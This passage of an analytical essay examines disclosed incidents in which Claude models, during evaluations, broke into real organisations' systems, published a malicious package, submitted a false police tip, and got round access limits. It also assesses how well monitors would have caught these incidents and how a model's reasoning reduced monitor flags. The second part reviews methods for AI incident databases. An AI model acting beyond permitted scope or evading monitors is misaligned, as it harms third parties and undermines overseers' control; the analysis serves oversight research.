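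Finding the known incidents again was still a useful check. It showed that their transcripts were in the collection, that the filter passed them on, and that Claude identified what had happened. If the scan had missed one, Anthropic would have learned that one of these steps was broken. But a mediocre scan could also have found them all, so passing the check doesn't show that the scan is good.

A harder test would be for someone who did not design the scan to seed it with transcripts of break-ins that its designers had never seen, then count how many reached a human reviewer. Anthropic already has such transcripts from a simulated capture-the-flag exercise it built, whose only solution lies outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. In every harmful run, however, the model treated the environment, or the people in it, as fake. Both were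 fake, so transcripts of real attacks might look different.

The victims' own records could provide more independent evidence. While Opus 4.7 was inside the real company's system, it found user accounts that Anthropic suspects other AI instances had left there. They may have come from the other three runs. Matching the company's server logs against the transcripts could show whether the scans had missed any intrusions. Waiting for victims to complain would not have worked, because neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had noticed anything.

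### Would the monitors have caught them?

Most of Anthropic's monitoring did not cover these runs. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company acknowledged that its monitoring work had overlooked evaluations, especially those built by third parties. It monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. If such a sample covered 10% of runs, even a perfect monitor would have only a 10% chance of catching an incident confined to one run.

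Anthropic then back-tested several monitors on the first three incidents to see what they would have done:

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers, judging actions alone | Flagged over 40% of turns | Flagged over 40% of turns | Flagged over 40% of turns |
| Auto mode, which blocks dangerous actions in Anthropic's coding tool | Blocked 66% of actions | Blocked 55% of actions | Blocked 7% of actions |
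| Offline monitor, which reads transcripts afterwards | Flagged about 1% of actions | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack | Flagged the incident, probably only because the model had described the harm |

The cyber classifiers would have blocked all three incidents, since a single flagged turn is enough to end a session. They look best by this measure, but they are designed to stop customers from using Claude for hacking, and hacking was the assigned task. When given the full transcript, they triggered within the first 7,000 tokens (word fragments), probably because the instructions described an offensive exercise. Even when they judged only the model's actions, they flagged many turns from before the model reached the internet.

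A harmless run of the same exercise would presumably set them off too. Anthropic does not use them in cybersecurity evaluations because they flag too much. If they had stopped all 141,006 runs in the July search, they would have caught all six bad runs, but with a precision of 0.004%, and they would have made the evaluations impossible.

Auto mode has the opposite weakness. Its instructions tell it not to block the intended activities of a capture-the-flag exercise, and Anthropic suspects the internal model's attack didn't stand out because it looked too much like an ordinary exercise. When auto mode blocks an action, the agent can try something else. In a limited number of replays, Mythos 5 often tried similar actions, which auto mode also blocked, while Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company.

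The offline monitor would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning, which repeatedly described the internet as simulated, the share of actions the monitor flagged rose from about 1% to about 50%, so a model's stated reasoning can affect what a monitor flags. Removing the reasoning from every transcript would not solve the problem, because the monitor flagged neither the actions nor their results in the internal model's transcript.

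The percentages in the table describe actions, while a company needs to know which sessions to investigate. The Mythos 5 session had 1,881 actions, so 1% is about 19 flags. That might sound like plenty, yet Anthropic concluded that the monitor would likely not have flagged the incident. In long sessions, a few flags are weak evidence. A monitor that wrongly flagged just 0.1% of harmless actions, independently of one another, would raise at least one false flag in 85% of harmless sessions of that length:

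1 − 0.999^1881 ≈ 0.85

Flagging a whole session because of a single flag would create an enormous number of alerts to review. Requiring 20 flags would reduce that number but would miss the Mythos 5 incident. Public health researchers face the same choice of unit when they decide whether to report sensitivity per day or per outbreak.

The transcripts also show how much time a monitor would have had. Mythos 5 reached the internet at about its 30th action and settled on its plan by the 69th, but it published the malicious package only around the 1,400th. Someone alerted to the plan when the model settled on it would have had more than 1,300 of the model's actions in which to stop it. Opus 4.7 found the real company at action 1,816 and was downloading every user's email address by action 1,841. An alert that reached a person an hour later could have been useful in the first case but too late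 in the second.

Anthropic has since built monitors that block an action before it runs, end the task and alert a person. It found that they reliably catch the behaviour in these incidents, but it built them in response to the incidents, so this is weak evidence that they would catch new ones. The back-test also covers only three of the four incidents and gives no false-positive rate for any monitor. Running the monitors on a few thousand harmless exercises would provide that rate without requiring new incidents.

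### True alerts that reviewers dismissed

In the August post, Anthropic said that some of its training environments, the tasks on which models practise and earn rewards, have flaws that allow reward hacking. It thinks such flaws may have contributed to the July incidents. Automated monitors flagged suspect environments, but in some cases human reviewers dismissed the flags as false positives, so the flawed environments stayed in training for longer than they should have.

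Those flags concerned training environments, and there is no indication that anyone had dismissed an alert about the four break-ins. Anthropic did not disclose how many flags reviewers had wrongly dismissed, or why. Their workload may have contributed. By spring 2026 the company was producing environments faster than its systems could check them, and a person had to make a decision about every flagged one. Anthropic froze changes to its environments for about a month in April, and during that time it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use, for problems that included cheating and broken tasks.

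Wrongly dismissed flags delay the repair and also distort the monitor's score. Suppose 75 environments are flawed and a monitor raises 100 flags, 60 of them correct. Reviewers uphold 45 of the correct flags and dismiss the other 15, along with the 40 false ones.

| | True figure | What the records show |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 60% | 45% |
| Flaws the monitor detected | 60 of 75 (80%) | 45 confirmed |
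| Flaws the company fixed | 45 of 75 (60%) | 45 |

Engineers who see a precision of 45% may raise the threshold to reduce false alarms. If they retrain the monitor on the reviewers' decisions, it will learn to ignore the kinds of flaw the reviewers failed to recognise.

Wrongly dismissed flags take much less work to count than missed events in unflagged data, because a second reviewer would need to check only the 55 dismissed flags. More than a quarter of those would be real incidents. Anthropic is tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag and working with the people who build the environments to make its flags more precise.

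Anthropic also changed its judgment of the break-ins. On 30 July, it considered them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models seemed to think they were in a simulation. Six weeks later, after replaying parts of the transcripts with altered evidence, it concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based on what Claude said it believed. Nobody disputed that the break-ins had happened, but a classifier for misaligned behaviour would have been evaluated against a different reference standard in September than in July.

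### A false police tip, found after 72 days

On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed further cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude models had run commands on a server by exploiting a basic flaw, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic described the real-world impact as minimal and the behaviour as significantly less severe than the earlier break-ins.

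In one case, a test asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July, the model reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip claiming to have seen someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. The instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and entering personal data, but not submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

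Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 or 8 October, a delay the police called unacceptable. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic contacted them, and then found that the website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it. The spam filter, rather than the speed of Anthropic's response, kept the harm small.

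| Event | When it happened | When Anthropic found it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in by the early Opus 4.6 | January | August | 6 to 8 months |
| Earliest of the incidents found in July | April | 24 July | 12 to 16 weeks |
| False police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 72 days |

Detection took up most of the delay. In the police case, Anthropic didn't know about the tip until 72 of the 81 days before 7 October had passed. After the July search, it notified its partner and began contacting the victims within three days of identifying the incidents. Continuous monitoring could have saved months, compared with the days that quicker reporting would have saved. PyPI's security system removed Mythos 5's malicious package within an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it.

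The police tip predates the results of the 481-million-transcript scan, which Anthropic published on 9 September. The two disclosures are compatible because the scan's clean result applied only to incidents as severe as the four break-ins. The tip's transcript may not have been in the collection, or Claude may have reviewed it and judged it minor. If it was included, the filter should have passed it on, since the task took place on a live website. Either way, a search that reports only the most serious events shows little about how many less serious ones there are.

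Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Staff tested its new tooling on the cases in the October report, and it blocked all of them. The company already knew about those cases, as it did about the four break-ins.

### Independent review

Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of the four break-ins. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. It initially runs for eight weeks and can be extended. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December 2026.

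METR has published a narrower review of Anthropic's August risk report, one of the company's regular assessments of its models' dangers. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied solely on the report's internal version and called their work "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto publication or redact the text, but it made no redactions. A review of this kind can test a company's reasoning but can't identify transcripts the company failed to search.

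The full investigation could establish how many transcripts Claude flagged in the wider scan, how many of them staff read, and how often staff dismissed an alert that METR considers real. Reading transcripts at random would reveal much less about how many incidents the scan missed. Even if 3,000 randomly chosen transcripts contained no incidents, about 9,200 of the 9.2 million escalated transcripts could still contain one. Checking which transcripts nobody has searched may be more useful, since preparing the files for METR was enough to uncover the fourth incident.

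## AI incident databases read as disease surveillance

Anthropic could search its own transcripts for break-ins, but nobody has a complete record of the harm that AI systems cause across society, so researchers rely on public collections of news reports. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes the two best known. The AI Incident Database, to which volunteers submit articles, had 1,460 incidents by mid-2026. A monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, had 9,218. The monitor uses language models to select news stories and may list one incident several times if articles about it appear more than four days apart.

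A rising count of incidents is hard to interpret because it combines three quantities:

reported incidents = amount of use × harmful events per use × share of events that reach the database

Doubling any one of them doubles the count:

| | Uses | Harmful events per million uses | Share reported | Reported incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 200 million | 1 | 5% | 10 |
| More harm per use | 200 million | 2 | 5% | 20 |
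| More use | 400 million | 1 | 5% | 20 |
| More reporting | 200 million | 1 | 10% | 20 |

The share of cases that reach a database is probably low for most kinds of harm. Someone has to notice the harm, recognise that AI played a part, record it and report it, and then the database has to pick up the report and accept it as relevant. If half of the remaining cases passed each of these six steps, the database would contain 1.6% of all cases. Sudden, dramatic events in English-speaking countries pass these steps more easily than slow harm to people whom journalists seldom cover.

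### Six phases borrowed from epidemics

During COVID-19, governments used phases such as "acceleration" and "decline" to guide decisions while case counts were unreliable. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, propose doing the same for AI incidents. Their method has four steps:

1. Correct for reporting delay. If 40% of incidents normally reach the database within a month, and it has four from last month so far, the estimate for that month is 4 ÷ 0.4 = 10.
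2. Divide by exposure, the amount of use that could have led to harm, such as miles driven.
3. Adjust for media attention, using a regression that estimates how the number of incidents varies with Google searches on the topic.
4. Assign a phase, based on how far the adjusted figure is from its long-run average and whether it has risen over three months.

| Phase | Meaning |
|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | Nobody has reported an incident |
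| Rare occurrence | Scattered incidents at a very low rate |
| Rapid expansion, unmitigated | Incidents grow faster than use |
| Endemic, unmitigated | The rate is stable and high |
| Endemic, mitigated | Incidents continue, but less often and less severely |
| Rare, mitigated | Incidents are few and mild, and controls work |

The rules that assign these labels use only the level and trend of the figures. "Endemic, mitigated" therefore means a moderate rate that is not rising, whether or not anyone has acted to reduce the harm.

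### The self-driving car test

Abraham and colleagues tested the method on self-driving cars because California requires companies that test them to report collisions and miles driven. The AI Incident Database had 75 relevant incidents from July 2014 to February 2025, and 57% of months had none. The mean reporting delay was 170 days, but the fitted delay curve has a median of only about 17 days, so a minority of very late reports accounts for much of the mean.

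The researchers assigned phases to each month twice, once from the database and once from the mandatory collision reports. The two phases matched in 15.3% of months. Cohen's kappa measures how far such agreement exceeds chance. If each record kept its own mix of phases but in random order, 9.7% of months would match, so

kappa = (0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

People who sorted incident reports for Mengesha and colleagues agreed with one another at an average kappa of 0.56 on one topic and 0.68 on another, where 1 is perfect agreement.

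Some disagreement was unavoidable because the database had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months compared. Those months were classed as "no evidenced occurrence", a phase the collision record never received, so kappa could not have exceeded 0.40. In the other 39 months, 13 phases matched, compared with about eight expected by chance. If the collision record had a similar mix of phases in those months as in all 85, kappa for those months alone would be only about 0.15.

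The paper dates the comparison from January 2019 to February 2025, which is 74 months, not 85. It also says that California had a collision every month, but the list published by the California Department of Motor Vehicles shows none in April or November 2020.

The reference standard is a bigger problem. NBC Bay Area reported that the state's collision reports covered only testing, so paid robotaxi rides were exempt. The Frisc, a San Francisco news site, found that the robotaxi company Waymo had filed no state report on a six-car pile-up that killed a man in January 2025.

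The official mileage has the same gap. California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025) reports 4.5 million test miles for the year to November 2024, down from more than 9 million the year before. But Waymo alone drove 18.5 million driverless miles in San Francisco and Los Angeles in 2024, according to figures in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The study's exposure measure therefore halved while driverless driving was growing rapidly.

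Many of the reported collisions are also trivial. Teoh and colleagues read the reports that companies had to file under similarly broad federal rules, and judged that only 22% of the crashes might have been serious enough for a reasonable person to call the police. So the kappa of 0.062 comes from comparing newsworthy incidents with test collisions that were probably mostly minor. It shows that the two records disagree, but it doesn't measure how well either one tracks danger.

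One episode shows how news reports can mislead. In October 2023 the robotaxi company Cruise suspended operations after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Its reported collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none, but press coverage increased the number of incidents in the database.

### Does expert reading do better?

Abraham and colleagues conclude that experts should assign the phases, with the statistics as one input. In their conference abstract, they go further and state that experts reading the same data recover boundaries that the statistics miss.

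The evidence comes from a single exercise. The researchers read the database's reports, excluded Tesla incidents because a human was supervising those cars, and identified three turning points in California: Waymo's first incident in February 2016, Cruise's expansion in June 2022 and Cruise's exit in October 2023. They say they could identify two of the most important shifts in the collision record from these events.

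The dates match shifts in the collision record only loosely. A statistical search of that record found shifts in April 2020, February 2021, December 2021, August 2023 and November 2024. The shift closest to June 2022 came six months earlier, and the one closest to October 2023 came two months earlier. About three-quarters of the months from January 2019 to February 2025 are within six months of one of the five shifts, so a date picked at random would often fall as close to a shift as June 2022 does. No event in the reading corresponds to the other three shifts, and February 2016 is too early to check.

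Hindsight could explain much of the success. The researchers deliberately left out companies' safety reports, but they already knew that Cruise had collapsed and what the collision record looked like. They had no independent panel or preset rule for how close a date had to be to count. They also assumed that companies avoid making their cars more dangerous, so they looked for new deployments. They acknowledge that this approach detects changes in the amount of driving, not in danger per mile.

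An expert can still know things that the statistics lack, such as that the extra reports in October 2023 were about a company taking its cars off the road. To test how much this helps, researchers could give several experts only the reports published so far, record the phase each one chooses, and check those choices against later data. The test would have to use future months, since any expert on self-driving cars remembers the Cruise crash.

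### Deepfakes and a weaker measure of exposure

In early 2026, a blog post by the AI Incident Database described deepfake-enabled fraud as "a default business model". Four days later, *The Guardian* reported this as a study's finding. Abraham and colleagues cite this as an example of the demand for declarations like this. Their own deepfake analysis uses 296 incidents from March 2017 to September 2025, but no official record exists to compare them with.

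Nobody counts how often people make deepfakes either. As a substitute, the researchers counted stars (user bookmarks) for eight deepfake projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, and halved each star's weight every 24 months. Stars measure interest in free tools rather than how often people use them, and they leave out commercial services.

The analysis found a lasting shift in March 2022. For the next 43 months, the adjusted risk averaged 0.43 standard deviations above its long-run mean, which the paper calls "endemic, unmitigated". It attributes the shift partly to the release of a face-swapping tool called Roop, but its own appendix links Roop to an explosion of deepfakes in 2023. The label also depends heavily on the analyst's choices. For February to September 2025, the paper's different versions give these results:

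| Version of the analysis | Phase |
|---|---|
| Three phases, three time segments (main result) | Endemic, unmitigated |
| Six phases, three time segments | Endemic, mitigated |
| Six phases, five time segments | Rare, mitigated |

Those months averaged 13.2 incidents each, the most in the whole period. They get the label "rare" in the five-segment version because stars had increased even faster. A regulator would respond very differently to each of the three labels, and no outside evidence can show which is right.

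Two of the adjustments might remove real harm from the figures. People may search for "deepfake" because deepfakes are spreading, in which case correcting for searches subtracts part of the real increase. The regression also includes a curve for growth over time, so smoothly accelerating harm is counted as part of the expected trend. Harm could therefore still be growing when the adjusted figure is flat.

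Sparse data also weaken the paper's policy findings. The paper reports that risk fell significantly after TikTok changed its rules in August 2020. At the time, the database was gaining about 0.3 deepfake incidents a month, so the three-month periods before and after the change would contain about one incident each.

### Estimating harm and exposure separately

Mengesha and colleagues start with a narrowly worded question and estimate harm and exposure separately for two periods. They then classify the change:

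| | Exposure falling | Exposure rising |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per exposure rising | Concentrating | Escalating |
| Harm per exposure falling | Receding | Mitigating |

If the evidence can't support a direction for both, the case is "unclassifiable". Deepfake investment scams in the United States were classified this way because nobody knows how many scam attempts people receive.

The main example is the yearly number of conversations about suicidal thoughts or self-harm in which a chatbot encourages US users or fails to discourage them. A search of the AI Incident Database found at least two cases in 2024 and at least 10,014 in 2025. Most of the increase came from two reports that each covered many cases, one of which was OpenAI's statement about users with signs of suicidal thoughts. A company can therefore make harm appear to rise several thousandfold by publishing a statistic.

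For a better estimate, the researchers took OpenAI's figure that 0.15% of weekly users have such conversations and applied it to all major chatbots in both years. They multiplied the result by the share of replies that OpenAI rated undesirable in its tests: about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% after that.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
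| Those with a harmful reply | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Share with a harmful reply | 60% | 33% | × 0.55 |

The result is "mitigating", with a weight of 58.6%, compared with 31.6% for "unclassifiable" and 9.8% for "escalating". These weights depend on how much error the analyst assumes in the estimates. Mengesha and colleagues assumed that each harm figure could be wrong by a factor of two. Under their formula, assuming a factor of four would reduce "mitigating" to about 31% and raise "unclassifiable" to about 57%.

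Separating harm from exposure is clearly better than counting incidents, but the two estimates here are not independent, because the harm figure is the exposure figure multiplied by a failure rate. The finding that conversations became safer therefore depends almost entirely on OpenAI's ratings of its own models. Those ratings are based on deliberately difficult conversations, so they probably overstate how often the models fail in ordinary ones.

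Annual totals also don't show when the harm occurred. Under the same assumptions, there were about 31,000 harmful conversations a week in January 2024 and 29,000 in December 2025. If use grew steadily during 2025, the weekly number peaked at roughly 150,000 in July, then fell by about four-fifths by December. A comparison of the annual totals shows only an increase from 2024 to 2025.

The two frameworks also give different results for self-driving cars. Abraham and colleagues classified them as being in "rapid expansion" in February 2025, based on an adjusted count of four incidents that month. Mengesha and colleagues classify the change from 2024 to 2025 as "mitigating", because the crash rate fell from 9.4 per million miles to about 5.4. Federal crash reports rose from 537 to 1,021, but estimated mileage more than tripled.

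The federal figures at least come with a relevant denominator, but the reporting rules changed between the two periods. Teoh and colleagues note that from 16 June 2025 companies no longer had to report many minor crashes. Comparing trends cancels out a reporting bias only if the bias stays the same, so some of the apparent improvement may be a drop in reporting.

### From late description to early warning

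Abraham and colleagues date the shift in deepfake incidents to March 2022, a year before the raw counts surged, but they found that date using data up to September 2025. In March 2022, the rate was rising from about 0.3 to 0.7 incidents a month. Ten months at the old rate would produce three incidents on average, and seven or more about 3% of the time. Ten months at the new rate would produce seven on average, so an analyst watching the raw counts would have needed about that long to have reasonable evidence of a change, by which time the surge had begun.

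To give an early warning, their method would need faster reports and a direct monthly measure of use. The researchers would also have to fix the settings in advance, publish a phase each month using only the data available then, and keep every declaration so that others could count the late and false ones. Such a trial may soon be possible with self-driving cars. California updated its autonomous vehicle rules on 28 April 2026 (California State Assembly, 2026), and California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* lists wider collision reporting and data on miles travelled among the changes.

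Mengesha and colleagues' framework would need to use shorter periods. It would also need the companies that run the chatbots to report how many relevant conversations take place each month and how often a fixed test finds a harmful reply in a random sample of those conversations. Their software can compare months, but it waits three months for late reports.

Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that, even with better data, the framework could not detect a new kind of harm. Someone has to think to ask about a harm before anyone can measure its trend. The calculation also divides this period's harm by the last period's, which is impossible when the earlier figure is zero.
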